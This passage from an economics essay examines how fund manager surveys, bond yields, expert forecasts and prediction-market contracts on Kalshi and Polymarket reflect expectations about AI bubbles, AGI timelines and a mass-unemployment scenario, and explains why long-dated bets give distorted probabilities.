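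Bank research on AI investment also assumes a fairly familiar future. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Its economists find this reasonable because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. The comparison makes sense if AI resembles those technologies, but it would be a poor guide to an economy growing by 30% a year.

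### The tail risks fund managers name

Each month Bank of America asks a few hundred fund managers which tail risk worries them most. In November 2025, 45% named a bubble in AI shares, up from 30% a month earlier (The DESK's *Investor Demand*). An AI bubble was again the most common answer in February 2026 (investingLive, 2026).

Bank of America surveyed 190 managers between 6 and 12 February, according to *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (Cingari, 2026). Software shares had just fallen because investors thought AI was good enough to threaten software companies, but the managers' main fear was still that AI companies were overvalued. A record share of them, nearly a third, said companies were investing too much.

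By September, a disorderly rise in bond yields had become the top tail risk, named by a third of managers (Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026)). The bank published that survey a week after the extinction warnings. If it collected the answers on the same schedule as in February, many managers replied before they had heard of Coxon. The October survey is a better test. Bond yields came first again, and 23% of managers named an AI bubble.

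In November, after the fall in AI shares, an AI bubble was again the most common fear among fund managers, named by 34%. The fear that large data-centre operators would be unable to repay their debts came second, and only 13% named bond yields (Kommersant's *Bank of America*, 2026). Managers also acted on their fear of a bubble. The percentage holding more technology stocks than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding fewer, fell from 37% to 12%, the largest drop since 2006. Just over half expected a major AI company to announce a cut in investment within six months, but only 3% predicted a recession (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026).

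These percentages measure how many managers named each risk, not how likely they think it is. A manager who sees a 15% chance of a bubble bursting and a 10% chance of extinction will name the bubble, and so will one who has never thought about extinction. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that AI also came first in a separate question about what might disrupt markets, but that question does not specify whether AI would do so by failing or by succeeding.

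Regulators worry about similar things. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, told G20 ministers that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) lists the dangers as high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks. At a meeting of central bankers in Portugal that summer, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo said AI would affect financial stability whether it exceeded expectations or fell short of them (The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026)).

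Economists have had few occasions to give a probability either. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of leading economists and finance scholars, and after the Citrini essay it asked its finance panel what would follow "if an AI-driven services productivity boom materializes over the next five years" (Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*). The question assumed the boom, so the answers cannot show how likely the panel thought it was. In September the Center asked about the scale of AI investment. Its columnist Duncan Weldon wrote that investors' worries had shifted over the previous two years from AI not working, to AI working so well that it destroys software companies, to overvaluation (Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026)). He mentioned the extinction warnings at the start, then turned to risks he thought few could safely ignore, whether or not they took extinction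 seriously.

Investors who fear that shares are overvalued could hold almost any view of the distant future. Railway shares crashed in the nineteenth century, but railways still transformed the economy.

### Forecasts of when it will arrive

Forecasters who do give dates are often predicting different things, which explains part of the distance between them.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability |
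|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 10% before 2030, 50% by 2050, 20% after 2100 |
| Metaculus, since autumn 2023 | AI matches human intelligence | Above 95% before 2040 |
| Kalshi, March 2026 | OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence | 53% before 2030 |

Cotra forecast an effect on the world, whereas the other two forecasts concern what AI can do. An AI system could match human experts at every mental task years before growth reached 30%, because people would still have to build factories, change laws and reorganise companies. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AI to be important are probably more likely to do so.

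Bond prices are hard to reconcile with the later two forecasts if such AI would quickly make money worthless. By the formula used earlier, a 95% chance of this within thirty years would add up to 10 percentage points to a thirty-year yield. A 53% chance within ten years would add up to 7.6 points to a ten-year yield, but the whole ten-year real yield was 2.91% in December 2026. So unless something else is holding yields down by several points, bond traders must expect human-level AI later than these forecasters do, or expect it to change the economy less or more slowly. The second possibility seems at least as likely as the first, since the Federal Reserve officials and banks that discuss AI at length mostly discuss productivity gains of about a percentage point.

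### Betting on general AI and on the Citrini scenario

The 53% in the table is the price of a bet on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 53 cents suggests a probability of about 53%. Kalshi describes the event as OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence before 2030, with AI agents that outperform people in essentially all cognitive areas. The bet does not depend on growth, jobs or safety. A bettor might also expect a rival to achieve it first, or a dispute over whether OpenAI had succeeded.

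Kalshi's other contract concerns the Citrini scenario, in which AI causes mass unemployment and a financial crisis. It opened on 25 February 2026, three days after the essay describing the scenario appeared, and closes on 1 July 2028 (Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*). It pays if official releases before the closing date show that at least three of five conditions have been met. None of them mentions AI, and the recession of 2008–09 would have met three.

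| Condition | Met in 2008–09? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | No, it peaked at 10.0% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract opened | Yes, measured from the 2007 peak |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix | Yes |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in any quarter | No |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Yes |

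The contract started at around 10 cents. By sometime in March, it cost more than 30 cents and bettors had traded over $14 million. It was at 31 cents in mid-June, according to Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*

One of the five conditions has probably been met since then. Labour's share of US income fell below half in the third quarter of 2026, according to the figure published in November. The rules require the first published value for the quarter, which the government normally releases in late November. This condition was the easiest to meet, because the share can fall below 50% without a crisis or even a recession.

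Two more of the contract's conditions still have to be met, and at the end of 2026 that looked a long way off. Employers were hiring, and inflation was high enough that falling prices seemed distant. The S&P 500 was at about 6,900 when the contract opened and about 7,800 in October, so it would have had to fall nearly 40% from its October level to meet the second condition. A local housing slump is easier to imagine, since it only has to happen in one city.

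Even at 31 cents, bettors may have thought the scenario much less likely than 31%, because the contract pays in a depression, when an extra dollar is worth more. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a depression as in ordinary times, the price implies a probability of about 18%. If artificial general intelligence would make people rich, the price of a bet on it would instead understate its probability, because the winnings would matter less to them. These corrections are probably smaller for people who bet a few hundred dollars for fun than for a pension fund protecting its savings.

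### Why long-dated bets give distorted odds

A bettor has to pay now and may wait years for the result, while the same money could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone considers an event 1% likely, but a contract that pays $1 in four years if it happens trades at 10 cents. The contract looks far too expensive, so a sceptic could bet against the event by paying 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. He expects to receive 99 cents in four years, a return of about 2.4% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, he would earn more there, so he doesn't bet and the price stays at 10 cents.

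The next table shows the range of prices at which neither side has a reason to bet, assuming savings earn 4% and the exchange pays no interest on money tied up in bets.

| Probability everyone believes | Bet lasts 1 year | Bet lasts 4 years | Bet lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 15 cents | 1 to 33 cents |
| 10% | 10 to 13 cents | 9 to 23 cents | 7 to 39 cents |
| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 43 to 57 cents | 34 to 66 cents |

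The distortion is worst for unlikely events in the distant future, such as a tail risk from AI. Prices are more informative about events with moderate odds over a few years. On the same assumptions, a March 2026 price of 53 cents for a bet on artificial general intelligence before 2030 fits any probability estimate between about 45% and 62%. Exchanges that pay interest on bettors' money narrow these ranges.

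Thin trading adds to the problem. People had bet only about $319,000 in total on the size of Anthropic's IPO. At that point, the most popular answer, $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents to bet on and 37.3 cents to bet against. One of the two bets must win, so together they should cost $1, but they cost $1.06. Because of that gap, a trader who thinks the probability is off by three or four points can't profit from correcting it. A firm that could move the Treasury market would have little interest in a contract where it can win only a few thousand dollars.

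Short bets avoid the long wait, but they cover only the near future. In October 2026, bettors on Polymarket saw a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, but that price contains no information about 2035. Shares can also fall a long way without meeting a contract's definition of a burst bubble, so 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) goes too far in reading the price as a 94% chance that the boom in AI shares would hold through December. AI shares did fall sharply a few weeks later.

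A contract on extinction itself would be the least informative, since no buyer could ever collect. Sceptics could push the price towards zero by betting against extinction, but this would tie up their money. Over ten years, with savings earning 4%, they would earn more by saving than by betting at any price below about 32 cents on the dollar. A price anywhere from 2 to 30 cents would therefore be consistent with any belief about AI.

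Two people can avoid this problem if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives a believer $100 now, and trusts her to pay back $200 in ten years if humanity is still alive. If a dollar is worth as much to her now as it would be then, the deal makes sense for her only if she puts the chance of extinction above 50%. But the bet is a loan at about 7% a year, and she wouldn't have to repay an ordinary loan after extinction either. If she can borrow $100 elsewhere at 4%, she will owe only $148 in ten years, so the ordinary loan is the better deal however likely she thinks extinction is.
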